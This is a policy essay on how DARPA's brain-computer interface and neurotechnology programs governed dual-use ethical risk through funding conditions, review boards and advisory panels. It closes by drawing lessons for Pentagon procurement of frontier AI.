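# How defense-funded neurotechnology programs governed dual-use risk, and lessons for frontier AI

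## DARPA's brain research and how to tell whether oversight constrained it

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research for the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025. Since the 1970s, it has funded neurotechnology, meaning devices and methods that record from, stimulate or otherwise alter the nervous system. Its best-known projects are brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain signals into commands for a machine or send signals from a machine into the brain. DARPA has also funded brain stimulation to treat depression and implants that help patients form memories.

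Most of DARPA's brain research has medical uses. Some of it could also be used in weapons, in interrogation or to make healthy soldiers perform better. Over the decades, review boards, outside ethicists, medical regulators and Congress have all had some say in the work. How much they changed it matters again because the Pentagon now buys from frontier AI companies, the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, and faces a similar mix of benefit and danger. Judging their influence requires some knowledge of how DARPA operates, since overseers can only stop something at a point where someone makes a decision about it.

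### How DARPA starts and stops work

The Eisenhower administration founded DARPA in 1958 in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik, and "Defense" was added to its name in 1972. It remains small. Defense One's *The Pentagon's Push to Program Soldiers' Brains* reported that in 2018 it had about 220 employees and a budget of about $3 billion a year. Roughly 100 of the employees were program managers, who oversaw about 2,000 agreements with companies, universities and government laboratories.

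Most decisions go through the program manager, who comes from a university or industry. Managers usually serve five years, according to *DARPA Neurotechnology*, a survey of about 40 programs by the newsletter Codon. In that time a manager designs a program, issues the public call for proposals (usually a "broad agency announcement"), picks the teams and decides whether to keep funding them. The survey found that eight managers had led most of the neurotechnology programs of the previous 24 years. Codon suspects that they did much to sustain the agency's long interest in the brain by winning promotion and hiring people who shared it. Justin Sanchez, who started several of the programs described below, rose to head DARPA's Biological Technologies Office. Another manager, the neurologist Geoffrey Ling, told Defense One that colleagues had told him the agency's attitude was "We try to find ways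 to say yes, not ways to say no."

Managers can still say no, usually by setting milestones. When DARPA agreed in 2014 to put $40 million over four years into memory implants, the full sum depended on meeting technical milestones, according to Science & Enterprise's *DARPA Funding Development of Brain Implants to Boost Memory* (2014). A later program for wearable interfaces also proceeded in stages. According to DARPA's *Nonsurgical Neural Interfaces Could Significantly Expand Use of Neurotechnology* (2018), teams had to get a usable signal through skin, skull and brain tissue before moving on to decoding algorithms, safety tests in animals and, finally, human volunteers. These milestones covered whether a device worked and was safe, but not what an army might later do with it.

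DARPA's funding also ends when a project succeeds. "Once the tech matures, DARPA leaves," the biomedical engineer Dong Song, who worked on the memory implants, told Codon. The company Kernel licensed part of that technology, worked on it for about a year and dropped it. Any conditions DARPA attaches to its grants therefore apply to an early part of a device's life.

### Why the agency went into neurotechnology

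DARPA's own account, *Taking Neurotechnology Into New Territory* by Sanchez and Miranda, traces the first brain research of the 1970s to a vision of people and machines working in symbiosis. The computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider published that vision in 1960, before he directed the agency's information-processing office. *Close Coupled Man Machine Systems Research*, the closing report by program manager Judith Daly, gives the engineering argument of the time. A machine can easily flood its operator with information, but the operator can answer only through a few slow channels such as hands and voice. Signals from the brain, muscles or pupils might carry more information back to the machine. They might also let a computer detect when its operator was tired or overloaded.

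Healing became a public motive later, and the dominant one around 2013. DARPA's *SUBNETS Aims for Systems-Based Neurotechnology and Understanding* (2013) cited figures showing that mental disorders took up more hospital bed days among active-duty troops than any other cause. By 2018 the agency was also writing openly about healthy users, who might use its wearable interface to control drone swarms or active cyber defenses. Program manager Al Emondi said in DARPA's *Six Paths to the Nonsurgical Future of Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2019) that drones, AI and cyber operations could make conflicts unfold on "timelines that are too short for humans to effectively manage."

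Defense One argues that DARPA's focus on healing was partly a cover story, which officials adopted once mind-controlled weapons had become a public-relations liability, at about the time of a 2003 row over a DARPA surveillance program. Ling rejected the suspicion, pointing out that his prosthetics program published everything it did. The documents fit neither account well, because DARPA was public about both therapy and enhancement, though its emphasis shifted. In its strategic plan of February 2003, quoted in *DARPA on Your Mind* (Moreno, 2004), the agency invited readers to imagine soldiers who "only need use the power of their thoughts to do things at great distances." In a later review, *DARPA-funded efforts in the development of novel brain-computer interface technologies* (Miranda and colleagues, 2015), DARPA staff openly sorted the agency's programs into those that restore lost function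 and those that improve training and performance.

### The programs, from biocybernetics to N3

The first program, biocybernetics, began in fiscal year 1974, but the agency was already paying for work under that name. *Biocybernetics* (Thompson, 1973) reports on a University of California contract that took effect on January 1, 1972. A Harvard team tried to build a silent typewriter that ran on tiny muscle signals. Researchers at Stanford Research Institute tried to infer words from brain waves recorded at the scalp. Researchers at the University of Illinois studied the P300, a brain response to surprising, task-relevant events, and could use its timing to measure how long a person took to categorize something. Several laboratory demonstrations worked, but the program never got a closed loop between person and machine running in a realistic setting. Daly attributed this to shrinking funds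 and to the high cost of such a demonstration compared with its scientific value.

After a lull of about two decades, a 1999 program and its successor, Brain Machine Interfaces, paid for the experiments in which monkeys moved cursors and robot arms by neural activity alone. Augmented Cognition, which did not involve surgery, aimed to measure a soldier's mental load and adjust the equipment to match. *Neuroscience, Ethics, and National Security* (Tennison and Moreno, 2012) describes the program's "cognitive cockpit," which would deliver information through whichever of the pilot's senses was least burdened. Revolutionizing Prosthetics produced the brain-controlled arm that made DARPA's work famous. Narrative Networks, which opened in 2011, instead studied how stories affect the brain and behavior, with propaganda and radicalization in mind.

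Scientists at Wake Forest University and the University of Southern California recorded the firing patterns that preceded rats' correct answers in a memory task, then played those patterns back into the hippocampus, which made the rats 15 to 20 percent more accurate. The Restorative Encoding Memory Integration Neural Device (REMIND) program tested the method in monkeys, and Restoring Active Memory (RAM) tested it in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for treatment. Sanchez and Miranda report average improvements of 35 percent or more in these patients. Systems-Based Neurotechnology for Emerging Therapies (SUBNETS) also recruited patients who already had electrodes, and looked for ways to detect and correct the brain activity behind depression and post-traumatic stress.

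The three most recent programs in this line were designed to communicate with more neurons or to serve healthier users. Neural Engineering System Design (NESD) aimed at an implant that could communicate with up to a million neurons, when existing devices engaged a few hundred. DARPA's *Bridging the Bio-Electronic Divide* (2016) presented it as a foundation for treating blindness and deafness. Targeted Neuroplasticity Training (TNT) stimulated nerves outside the brain to speed up learning. DARPA's *TNT* page lists marksmanship, cryptography and foreign languages among the skills it might help teach. TerraDaily's *TNT Researchers Set Out to Advance Pace and Effectiveness*, a repost of a DARPA release, gives the target as an improvement of at least 30 percent over ordinary training. Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology (N3) is the wearable interface for able-bodied troops.

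Published dates for these programs do not always agree. For instance, Codon says RAM started in 2015, but DARPA's *Restoring Active Memory Program Poised to Launch* (2014) announced the first two university teams in July 2014. Underwood's *DARPA Aims to Rebuild Brains* (2013) had described the call for proposals a year before that. The table follows DARPA's announcements where they exist.

| Program | Main purpose | Dates | Money on record | Source for dates and money |
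|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biocybernetics | New channels from operator to computer | Fiscal 1974 to 1979 | 2,739 for fiscal 1976–79, evidently in thousands of dollars | Daly |
| Brain Machine Interfaces | Decoding brain activity in animals | From 2001 | Not stated | Codon |
| Augmented Cognition | Equipment that adapts to mental load | Early 2000s | Not stated | Tennison and Moreno |
| Revolutionizing Prosthetics | Brain-controlled artificial arms | In human use by 2012 | Not stated; at least $150 million for HAND, a related program from about 2004 | Defense One; Codon for HAND |
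| Narrative Networks | Effects of stories on brain and behavior | From 2011 | Not stated | |
| REMIND | Memory implant in animals | 2009 to 2014 | About $15 million | Sanchez and Miranda; Codon for money |
| SUBNETS | Implants for psychiatric illness | Announced October 2013 | Part of a planned $70 million that also covered RAM | DARPA; Underwood for money |
| RAM | Memory implant in patients | Teams chosen July 2014 | $40 million over four years | DARPA; Science & Enterprise for money |
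| NESD | Implant for up to a million neurons | Announced January 2016 | Up to $65 million over four years | DARPA |
| TNT | Faster learning through nerve stimulation | From 2016 | Not stated | Sanchez and Miranda |
| N3 | Wearable interface for healthy troops | Announced March 2018, teams chosen May 2019 | At least $125 million | DARPA and DARPA; Codon for money |

Spending totals depend on what is counted. Tennison, Moreno and Giordano, in *Security threats versus aggregated truths*, cite an estimate of at least $240 million for cognitive neuroscience by fiscal 2011, but it is unclear from their wording whether this covers one year or several. Sanchez and Miranda put DARPA's part in the White House's BRAIN Initiative at more than $500 million between 2013 and 2018. Codon puts the total since 1999 at more than a billion dollars, and adds that almost none of it has led to a technology widely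 used by soldiers or veterans.

### Two meanings of dual use, and three worries

Writers often call this research "dual use." Tennison and colleagues distinguish two meanings of the phrase: that research has both civilian and military uses, or that it can serve both benevolent and malevolent ends. According to *Wounds and Vulnerabilities*, a study of special operations forces in brain-interface research, the civilian-military meaning is older.

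Jan Scheuermann's brain implant shows why the difference between military use and harmful use matters. Scheuermann, who was paralyzed from the neck down, used electrodes in her brain to steer a robotic arm and feed herself a bar of chocolate. She later used the same interface to fly a simulated aircraft, which Defense One identifies as an F-35 fighter. This is dual use in the civilian-military sense, and no one has been harmed so far. If a wounded sergeant used the arm, that would be a military use and clearly a good one. A thief who broke into the implant's software and took control of the arm would be causing harm without any military involvement. A rule against military use would deny the sergeant the arm but would not stop the thief.

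The harmful uses people fear from military brain research are of three kinds, and an overseer who can deal with one kind may be unable to deal with another.

The most obvious dual-use risk is weapons. Moreno argued in 2004 that once a computer has digitized the signals that move an artificial arm, the same signals could travel over the internet to steer an aircraft or release its weapons. *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain* (Mantellassi and Madziwa, 2025), a primer from the UN's disarmament research institute, ranks the control of uncrewed vehicles among the most probable military uses of brain-computer interfaces, and a commander's direct manipulation of soldiers' behavior among the more speculative. It judges that most of the field is still in the laboratory.

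Enhancement means raising a healthy soldier's abilities above what health requires. It can go wrong even if it harms no enemy. Sanchez and Miranda themselves ask whether improving memory might worsen problem-solving, a risk that a badly injured patient could reasonably accept but a healthy person perhaps should not.

Consent is a worry even when the device is harmless and the purpose is good, because soldiers obey orders. Doug Weber, who managed TNT, told Waltz in *DARPA to Use Electrical Stimulation to Enhance Military Training* that he expected stimulation to be a choice. He also expected the first users to be the Department's civilian employees, since they have "a bit more autonomy" than enlisted troops. He thereby conceded that troops may be less free to refuse.

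### Four questions for any oversight mechanism

Government programs do a lot of ethics work, which can easily be mistaken for evidence that oversight changed something. Here, oversight counts as a constraint only if the record shows that someone refused, delayed, redesigned, ended or barred work or use because of it. Four questions help identify such cases.

1. Could the mechanism refuse or withhold something?
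2. Is there a recorded case in which it did?
3. Would the outcome have been the same without it?
4. Did it reach later military use, or only the conduct of research?

An ethics panel, the group of outside experts that advises a DARPA program, can't block a project as a review board can. It affects the program only if the manager chooses to listen. Hearsay is also weak evidence that oversight constrained a program. Ling told Defense One that colleagues had spoken of a congressional "directive" against building "a superperson," but he named no statute and no project that it stopped. His account alone doesn't show that Congress constrained the research.

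The hardest thing to establish is what would have happened without oversight. DARPA cut project after project from its biocybernetics program and supported only the University of Illinois for the full five years, but Daly blamed changes of program, organization and personnel, along with money, rather than oversight. DARPA's brain implants have gone only into volunteers with a medical need. DARPA gives the inherent risks of surgery as the reason, and doctors might well have refused to operate on healthy soldiers even without a review board. This limit on implants was DARPA's stated reason for starting N3, which seeks a brain interface for healthy soldiers that doesn't require surgery.

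The last question distinguishes oversight of experiments from oversight of how the resulting devices are used, which are often treated as the same thing. Rules that protect the people in an experiment may not cover the squadron that gets the device ten years later. Because so few of these devices have reached the field, the absence of known misuse is also weak evidence that anybody prevented it.

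A hypothetical case shows how to apply the questions. Suppose a university asks DARPA to fund a trial of a brain-stimulating headset on 60 soldiers during rifle training. The university's institutional review board, the committee that must approve any study on people, approves the plan. The Pentagon's human research protection official, who must approve it next, withholds approval because the soldiers' commanding officers would recruit the volunteers, and a private may not feel free to refuse a captain. The delay lasts four months, until the university hires civilian recruiters. Only 35 soldiers then sign up. Three years later, an infantry brigade buys the finished headset and orders all its soldiers to wear it.

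The official had the power to refuse the plan, and a dated letter proves that the official used it. The university's board had already approved the plan, so without the refusal the trial would very probably have gone ahead with captains doing the recruiting. The refusal constrained the trial, and the drop from 60 volunteers to 35 suggests that it protected someone. But the official had no authority over the brigade's purchase or its order, and the soldiers in that brigade have the same problem that the official had solved for the volunteers. An ethics panel's advice could have led to the same redesign if the program manager had accepted it, but a different manager could have ignored it.

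### How far the comparison with AI holds

DARPA's brain research is comparable to frontier AI in several ways. The Defense Department is a customer for both, and in each case it wants a general capability whose civilian and military uses nobody can cleanly separate. Both fields have outside advisers, promises of human control and talk of responsible use. Private money also plays a part in both. DARPA's *Towards a High-Resolution, Implantable Neural Interface* (2017) says the agency structured NESD to help successful devices into the commercial market, and Codon cites an expert estimate that DARPA has directly or indirectly funded half of the US companies making invasive neural interfaces.

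But the Pentagon gets involved later with frontier AI. DARPA paid universities for early research, years before there was a product, and could write conditions into the call for proposals and cut off a team between phases. With frontier AI, the Pentagon mostly buys models that companies have already built with private money, as in its 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It can decline to buy a model or test it before deployment, but it did not pay for the training and has little influence over how the company did it. The company can also refuse to supply its model, or supply it only on certain terms, which a university cannot do with a published result. The safeguard that worked in the invented case, the protection of human volunteers, is also largely missing. A brain implant cannot advance without volunteers, and protecting them gives a reviewer a legal reason to step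 in early, whereas a company can train a language model and sell it to an army without enrolling any research subjects.

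## Setting ethical conditions before money is awarded

A funder has the most influence over research before it awards any money. At that stage, applicants want the money, nobody has hired staff or built equipment, and changing the plan takes little more than rewriting it. DARPA can ask applicants to discuss a subject, score them on how well they do so, or reject any proposal that leaves the subject out. Its calls and announcements between 2011 and 2025 differ in how forcefully they addressed ethics.

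### What DARPA asked applicants

In its 2011 solicitation for *Narrative Networks*, a program on stories and the brain, DARPA asked researchers to find out how stories alter moral judgment in the brain and to double the military's ability to forecast a story's influence. It "highly encouraged" sensors that work at a distance without the subject detecting them, which would be useful in interrogation. None of the six criteria for scoring proposals concerned ethics. In descending order of importance, they were scientific merit, contribution to DARPA's mission, realistic costs, a realistic schedule, the team's experience, and plans for getting the technology to users. One heading includes the words "Ethical Considerations," but the text under it is about conflicts of interest. DARPA did withhold money for research on people until every required reviewer had approved it. That condition protects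 research volunteers but doesn't cover later military use of the sensors on other people.

Two years later, DARPA convened an outside panel of academics, medical ethicists and scientists to advise on the ethics of SUBNETS, its psychiatric implant program, and its other new neuroscience efforts. It also expected a presidential bioethics commission to oversee SUBNETS. Neither DARPA's program announcement nor the BRAIN Initiative's summary for grant seekers, *SUBNETS* (2013), included an ethics question for applicants.

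DARPA went further in 2018 with N3, its program to develop a wearable interface for healthy troops. Independent legal and ethical experts advised DARPA while it was forming the program, early enough to affect its purpose. Applicants then had to describe "mechanisms for identifying and addressing potential ethical and legal implications of their work." When it named the winning teams, DARPA (2019) added that outside experts had agreed to consider future military and civilian uses. Its announcements give no example of advice that changed the program's design.

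The most recent of these texts, DARPA's *Biological Technologies* (2025), is a call for proposals covering the whole Biological Technologies Office until September 2026. Its topics include cognition, fatigue and "optimized human performance." DARPA cut the scoring criteria to three: scientific merit, contribution to its mission, and realistic cost and schedule. The main text has no ethics question, though applicants who plan research on people or animals get a link to the approval rules.

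| Text | Ethics question for applicants | Scored in selection? | Outside ethics advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative Networks solicitation, 2011 | None | No | None mentioned |
| SUBNETS announcement, 2013 | None | Not stated | Panel to advise the program |
| N3 announcement, 2018 | How the team would identify and address ethical and legal implications | Not stated | Experts advised during the program's formation and afterward |
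| Office-wide call, main text, 2025 | None | No | None mentioned |

### What a poor answer could cost

Under its internal rules for solicitations, DARPA may reject a proposal that does not meet the stated requirements, but it must judge every other proposal by the criteria published in the call. If an applicant to N3 left out the ethics passage, DARPA could reject the proposal unread. An applicant who wrote a single sentence promising to consult the university's lawyers would have answered the question, however badly, and reviewers could mark the answer down only if one of the published criteria covered it.

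A program manager would still have some discretion, because in the 2011 call DARPA reserved the right to fund all, some or none of the proposals and to negotiate over parts of them. A manager who disliked the one-sentence answer could ask for a better one or choose another team. But a different manager might do neither, and a manager who rejected a proposal over its answer would probably leave no record that ethics was the reason.

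DARPA has set much stricter conditions on other subjects. In 2011 it said it would reject, without technical evaluation, any proposal that did not fully disclose a conflict of interest. *Targeted Neuroplasticity Training* (2016), the solicitation for its faster-learning program, applied the same rule to proposals without numerical targets and milestones, which DARPA would treat as "non-responsive." In 2025 DARPA was checking the senior staff on certain research awards for undue foreign influence. It ran this check separately from the scientific review and completed it before making the award. An ethics check could work the same way.

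DARPA made some ethical judgments binding on applicants by writing them as technical requirements. In its 2016 call, it limited the research to noninvasive stimulation of nerves outside the brain, reasoning that surgery might be justified for patients but was less suitable for healthy people. Applicants also had to identify possible side effects and plan how to reduce them. For N3, DARPA would consider only technologies with a viable path to use in healthy people. These rules addressed the wearer's safety but did not restrict the device's military use.

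### The National Research Council's five steps

DARPA had asked for advice on how to do this more systematically. In 2014, a committee of the US National Academies' National Research Council gave it a procedure for research on technologies that change quickly and are widely accessible. The committee's chapter *Findings and Recommendations* sets out five steps and an example of how an agency might carry out the first three.

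A hypothetical proposal helps explain these conditions. A university team wants to build a helmet that reads brain signals and writes to the brain with ultrasound. In the final test, a soldier wearing it will fly several armed drones. The proposal closely resembles DARPA's N3 program. According to the program page, *Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology*, avoiding surgery opens the technology to far more people.

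1. **Initial screening.** Every applicant names the ethical, legal and societal issues that the work might raise. An agency official then makes a separate assessment, which the applicant's answer does not bind. This covers classified projects too. The committee expected most proposals to pass at once, and thought that screening would rarely if ever occupy one employee full time. The helmet team writes about skin burns and the privacy of brain data. The official adds that commanders could order soldiers to wear the helmet, and that writing to the brain of someone who controls weapons might affect that person's judgment. The proposal goes on to review.

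2. **Further review of flagged proposals.** In the committee's example, a group of agency staff, with outside experts if needed, asks how likely and how serious each problem is. It can clear the proposal, recommend changes, recommend against funding or refer the matter upward. An agency might also go ahead more slowly, or pay for a study of the ethical problem alongside the main research. For the helmet, the group recommends starting with a version that only reads signals, and adding a study of whether stimulation makes people more willing to take risks.

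3. **Monitoring and midcourse correction.** The agency rechecks all its projects, including those that passed the first screening, because the committee thought that early predictions would often be wrong. In the second year, the added study finds that volunteers who receive stimulation react faster but approve simulated strikes on weaker evidence. The program manager suspends work on stimulation and rewrites the plan.

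4. **Public engagement.** The agency consults outsiders where this is useful, without having to reach agreement with them. The committee noted that US commanders could order their own troops to use a device but could not order allies to. DARPA therefore asks drone pilots, veterans and allied officers whether they would wear the helmet. If the project were classified, it could still ask people with clearances.

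5. **Periodic review of the process.** The agency checks that the procedure still serves its leaders' intentions and does not overburden researchers or managers. The committee was worried about well-meant policies turning into checklists. It did not ask agencies to count the proposals that the procedure had changed or stopped, although that number would be the best evidence of whether it worked.

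In this example, the procedure catches a problem that the applicants missed. But the reviewers can only make recommendations, and a program manager who wanted the drone demonstration could overrule them unless someone more senior stepped in. The committee preferred this arrangement because it wanted review to be "as lightweight as possible" and saw the procedure as help for well-meaning managers. To balance this, it recommended that an agency's leaders name someone accountable for ethical issues. It pointed to companies where quality engineers answer to a separate department as well as to the project leader, so they can report a problem without going through the leader.

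The committee also admitted that ethical problems are hardest to foresee at the start. Proposals for basic research usually name no application, so the official screening them knows least when plans are easiest to change. This makes monitoring at least as important as screening. Even so, the committee thought it was in an agency's own interest to try to foresee problems early. DARPA had already lost one project, a futures market for predicting political events, after the public objected that it might give people an incentive to commit terrorism.

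It is hard to tell whether DARPA adopted any of the steps. The N3 question to applicants matches the first half of the screening step, and the experts who agreed to follow N3 resemble the outside advisers the committee recommended. But DARPA did not credit the committee for either in its N3 announcements, and it had convened its neuroscience panel in 2013, before the committee reported. The 2025 call is stronger evidence, and it suggests that DARPA did not adopt the committee's advice on screening. The committee wanted every applicant to answer an ethics question, and an office-wide call would be the natural place to ask it, but DARPA left it out of the main text.

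### Research presented as therapy

DARPA's stated purpose for a program affects which questions reviewers think to ask before money is awarded. For a treatment program, they ask whether the benefit to patients justifies the risk to them, but for a program to control weapons, they also have to consider the people the weapons could harm. DARPA presented SUBNETS as treatment from the start. When it chose teams led by the University of California, San Francisco and Massachusetts General Hospital, it again said the aim was to reduce mental illness in service members and veterans (DARPA, 2014).

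Critics believe the medical purpose deflected questions about weapons. Defense One quotes the journalist Annie Jacobsen, who wrote in *The Pentagon's Brain* (2015) that DARPA's main goal in prosthetics was probably "to give robots, not men, better arms and hands." It also cites Sharon Weinberger's history of the agency, which recounts many times DARPA introduced a technology through an appealing use while hiding more troubling motives. Jan Scheuermann's case gives the critics some support. DARPA filmed her simulated flight about a year and a half after television viewers saw her use the robotic arm, and later disclosed the flight at a conference called Future of War.

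The officials replied that their purpose really was to help wounded and sick soldiers. Geoffrey Ling, who ran the prosthetics program, was an Army doctor preparing to deploy to Afghanistan when he interviewed at DARPA in 2002. He complained that most amputees still got an arm little better than a hook. Justin Sanchez said in DARPA's announcement that SUBNETS was for "servicemembers and veterans who have very few options with existing therapies."

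Ling's point that his program published everything is a fair answer to Jacobsen, whose claim, as Defense One quotes it, is an inference about motives. But it does little to address the worry about misuse, since publication also helps people who would misuse the research, and Ling conceded that "You can weaponize anything." The officials may have sincerely wanted to help patients, but an arm built for an amputee can still teach engineers how to build one for a robot. DARPA could have asked applicants about such uses without doubting anyone's motives.

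SUBNETS had an ethics panel, so its therapeutic purpose did not keep ethical questions out altogether. But DARPA put its ethics question to applicants in N3, a program openly meant for healthy troops, and not in the SUBNETS announcement. That fits the critics' view, although two programs five years apart are thin evidence, and DARPA may simply have become more careful.

The distinction between therapy and enhancement has since become less useful for deciding which ethical questions to ask. In its 2016 learning program, DARPA sought to enhance healthy adults but encouraged teams with access to patients to compare implanted electrodes with external ones. Researchers could then use what they learned from the patients to help design a training device for soldiers. N3's manager, Al Emondi, told AFCEA, a military communications and electronics association, that the technology would be safe for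 both patients and able-bodied people.

In DARPA's *CoasterChase* (2025), a single intervention serves as both treatment and enhancement. The program, worth up to $25 million, is meant to develop a capsule that soldiers would swallow and that would stay in the small intestine for at least five days. It would stimulate nerves there to adjust the body's response to stress, with the aim of improving decisions in combat and making post-traumatic stress disorder less likely. DARPA plans to stop at animal tests and pass the technology to other government partners for the first human trials. Any ethical conditions it sets for its own teams would therefore need to be renewed before those trials begin.

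### When the model already exists

All of these conditions depend on officials receiving a proposal before work begins, and a frontier AI company that trains a model with private money does not submit one to the Pentagon. Officials cannot ask the company to name the model's likely harms before training starts, request a slower or altered version, or withhold the second year's money because of what they learned in the first. The closest substitute for the committee's first two steps is the company's own review before training, which the company can change or drop.

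DARPA has this early influence when it pays for a model's development. In the October 2025 call, it invited proposals to advance biological and chemical foundation models "far beyond the state of the art." These large AI models, trained on data from those sciences, could help chemists design medicines, and perhaps poisons. DARPA listed the safety and security of AI for biological research as a separate, optional research topic. The call's main text does not require teams building these models to explain how they would prevent misuse.

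## Running an ethics advisory panel

DARPA rarely asked applicants about ethics, so in most of its brain research the subject came up only if outside advisers raised it. At first the agency did not welcome such questions. In June 2003 *Nature* published an editorial accusing Pentagon-funded scientists of failing to consider the potential uses of brain-machine interfaces. DARPA's chief scientist replied indignantly, suggesting that the editors were prejudiced and had overlooked the medical benefits, as Moreno recounts in *Neuroethics and the Third Offset Strategy* (2017).

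DARPA took ten years to convene its neuroscience panel. Moreno, a bioethicist who has advised the Defense Department, thought his own profession had been slow too. A landmark neuroethics conference in 2002 did not cover national security, and in 2017 he called continued neglect of the subject "a form of scholarly malpractice." The panelists therefore had only a modest literature to draw on.

### Who advised DARPA

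Most public information about membership comes from the advisers' biographies. According to Georgetown University's staff profile *James Giordano*, Giordano was an appointed member of DARPA's Neuroethics, Legal and Social Issues Advisory Panel. The Org's business directory entry *Karen Rommelfanger* lists the Emory University neuroethicist as a member of a DARPA neurotechnology panel on ethical, legal and societal implications (ELSI), which may be the same body under another name. Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke, and Steven Hyman, a neuroscientist and former director of the National Institute of Mental Health, have also advised DARPA on ELSI.

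"Appointed" suggests that DARPA picked its own advisers, though the biographies do not specify who chose them or how long their appointments lasted. *DARPA*, a volume for the agency's 60th anniversary in 2018, states that the purpose of engaging independent experts was "to further the necessary discussions" about the effects of neurotechnology on society. DARPA's program announcements do not specify how often the panels met, which documents they saw or whether a manager had to respond to their advice.

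Some advisers were close to the agency. A talk on managing the risks of brain research, given at the International Neuroethics Society's annual meeting in November 2014, listed both Giordano and DARPA's Justin Sanchez as authors. Familiarity helps an adviser get a hearing, but an adviser who knows the military well may also share its aims. *Emerging Neuroscience and Technology (NeuroS/T)* (2021), which Giordano published with a colleague, DiEuliis, after leaving the panel, urged the United States to develop a neuroscience "toolkit" for psychological operations and other missions to stay ahead of its rivals. The paper also listed N3 among programs aimed at psychiatric treatment, although DARPA designed N3 for healthy troops.

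A panel made up entirely of people who want the military to use neuroscience would be unlikely to ask whether an army should have the device at all, though such people can still object to a particular experiment and may be better at spotting a bad one. Outsiders cannot judge a panel's balance from a handful of names found in biographies.

### Ninety minutes on TNT

The best-documented ethics session took place at the kickoff meeting of TNT, the faster-learning program. Hyman led a 90-minute ethics discussion with research teams from seven universities. Doug Weber, the program manager, and a DARPA spokesperson later told Defense One what some of the questions were.

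The researchers asked who would decide how the technology was used and whether a superior could force subordinates to use it. They also asked whether genetic tests might predict who would respond to the stimulation and, if so, whether the tests would be compulsory and whether schools or employers could use the results to discriminate. Finally, they asked what would happen if the stimulation affected people's ability to tell right from wrong or control their behavior.

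None of these questions has a quick answer, and 90 minutes shared among seven teams comes to about 13 minutes each. "The main thing I remember is that we ran out of time," Weber told Defense One. He did not mention any decisions from the session.

The question about right and wrong was the one an experiment could have helped answer. Hyman worried about "cross talk." A device that writes signals into the brain would almost certainly affect circuits other than its target, including those involved in social and moral emotions, and he thought nobody could predict what this would do to the conduct of war.

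French and Sandstrom (2019), writing from outside the program, took this worry further in *Military Neuro-Interventions*, arguing that "merely making more efficient killers cannot be the goal." They drew on research suggesting that the brain has an empathic network and an analytic network, each of which suppresses the other. Good decisions require switching between them. Aiming a rifle is almost entirely analytic, so stimulation that improved a soldier's aim by strengthening the analytic network might also dampen empathy and make it harder to switch back. The soldier might then be worse at deciding whom to shoot.

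They asked whether commanders really had a problem with troops missing their targets, or whether choosing the wrong targets and the psychological injuries that follow were bigger problems. They would have preferred research on helping soldiers switch between the two networks. They also noted that DARPA had excluded memory research from TNT. They wanted researchers to study the long-term effects first, because soldiers might need repeated stimulation, perhaps even on deployment, if the new skills faded.

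French and Sandstrom admit that their argument rests on "a hefty assumption" that repeated stimulation would reduce the ability to switch. But that assumption would have been easy to test. A panel could have recommended that the marksmanship teams measure volunteers' empathy and moral judgment before and after training, and pause if either got worse. A question from the kickoff meeting would then have become a protocol requirement that an outsider could later check. Neither Weber nor Hyman mentioned such a test to Defense One.

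The Arizona State University team had an ethicist on staff, so it had more than 90 minutes of advice. Weber described the job as "looking over the horizon" for ethical conflicts before the technology was released. A staff ethicist can read drafts and see results as they come in more easily than a visiting panel can, but works for the team whose plans may need criticizing.

### No recorded change to a protocol, milestone or budget

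Judging by DARPA's announcements, the advisers' biographies and the recollections of Weber and Hyman, the neurotechnology panels advised but did not constrain. None of these sources identifies a protocol that a panel changed, a milestone that it added or a team that lost funding on its advice.

This is a weak finding, because unpublished advice leaves few traces even when it works. Suppose an adviser had persuaded a SUBNETS team to let patients switch off their own brain stimulators. The plan would already have included the switch when it reached the review board, and the researchers would later have published it as part of the device, probably without mentioning the adviser. If the team had rejected the idea, there would have been no record that anyone had suggested it.

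Without a record of a panel's advice and how managers responded, neither outsiders nor future program managers can tell whether the panel fixed problems or was ignored. The next manager may have to pay for the same good advice again. If a manager rejected a warning and the predicted harm then occurred, nobody would know the panel had given it.

### What the NIH publishes

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, also takes part in the BRAIN Initiative and has its own ethics advisers. Its Neuroethics Working Group, formed in the summer of 2015, is much more open than DARPA's panels. The NIH BRAIN Initiative publishes the group's membership and agendas, and many of its meeting summaries and recordings.

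| | DARPA's neurotechnology panels | NIH Neuroethics Working Group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Some known from biographies | Nine, listed online |
| Meetings | Frequency not stated | 19 from February 2016 to May 2025 |
| What they examine | New neuroscience programs; documents not stated | Proposed funding areas, and selected projects or applications |
| Public record | No minutes mentioned in announcements | Summaries of at least 13 of the 19 meetings, plus workshop reports |
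| Power to block funding | None | None stated |

The choice of experts can't explain the difference, since some have advised both agencies. Farahany co-chairs the NIH group, Rommelfanger is a member, and both have advised DARPA. DARPA's officials were also familiar with how the NIH worked. Hank Greely, a member of the NIH group's parent committee, wrote in The Neuroethics Blog (2016) that the committee met twice a year and that its ex officio members included representatives of DARPA and IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm.

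The NIH group has published practical advice. In May 2022 the NIH held a workshop on people with brain implants who still need care after their trial ends. Participants tried to define the minimum care these people should get and who should provide it. An official told The Transmitter that the group had also published guiding principles in the *Journal of Neuroscience*, and that a workshop on brain tissue research had included a theologian.

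Like DARPA's panels, the NIH group can only advise. Its formal charge from the NIH BRAIN Initiative is to recommend, inform and draft guidance. It can examine selected applications for ethical concerns and offer the researchers a consultation, but it cannot reject an application under that charge. If the group warns about a type of research and the NIH funds it anyway, an outsider can find the published warning and ask why.

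DARPA director Stefanie Tompkins relayed a committee's recommendations on neurotechnology in a talk summarized by the research company NSI. The recommendations included publicly declaring concerns about the technology's use, reviewing those concerns regularly and constantly engaging with the public.

### Early advice in an AI program

DARPA has been more forthcoming about ethics advice in some of its AI work. One example is Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy (URSA), a program to build drones that would move through a city ahead of a patrol. When a drone spotted an unknown person, it would give a warning or an instruction such as "turn north" and observe how the person responded. It would then report the response to a human, who would judge whether the person was a threat.

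The program manager, Lt. Col. Philip Root, consulted ethicists before DARPA had signed contracts with the companies that would build the system. He said in Defense One's *Here’s the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project* (2019) that this had proved "absolutely essential." Federal Computer Week (2019) adds that a panel of lawyers, ethicists, philosophers and academics met quarterly and gave written technical guidance. These details are missing for the neurotechnology panels.

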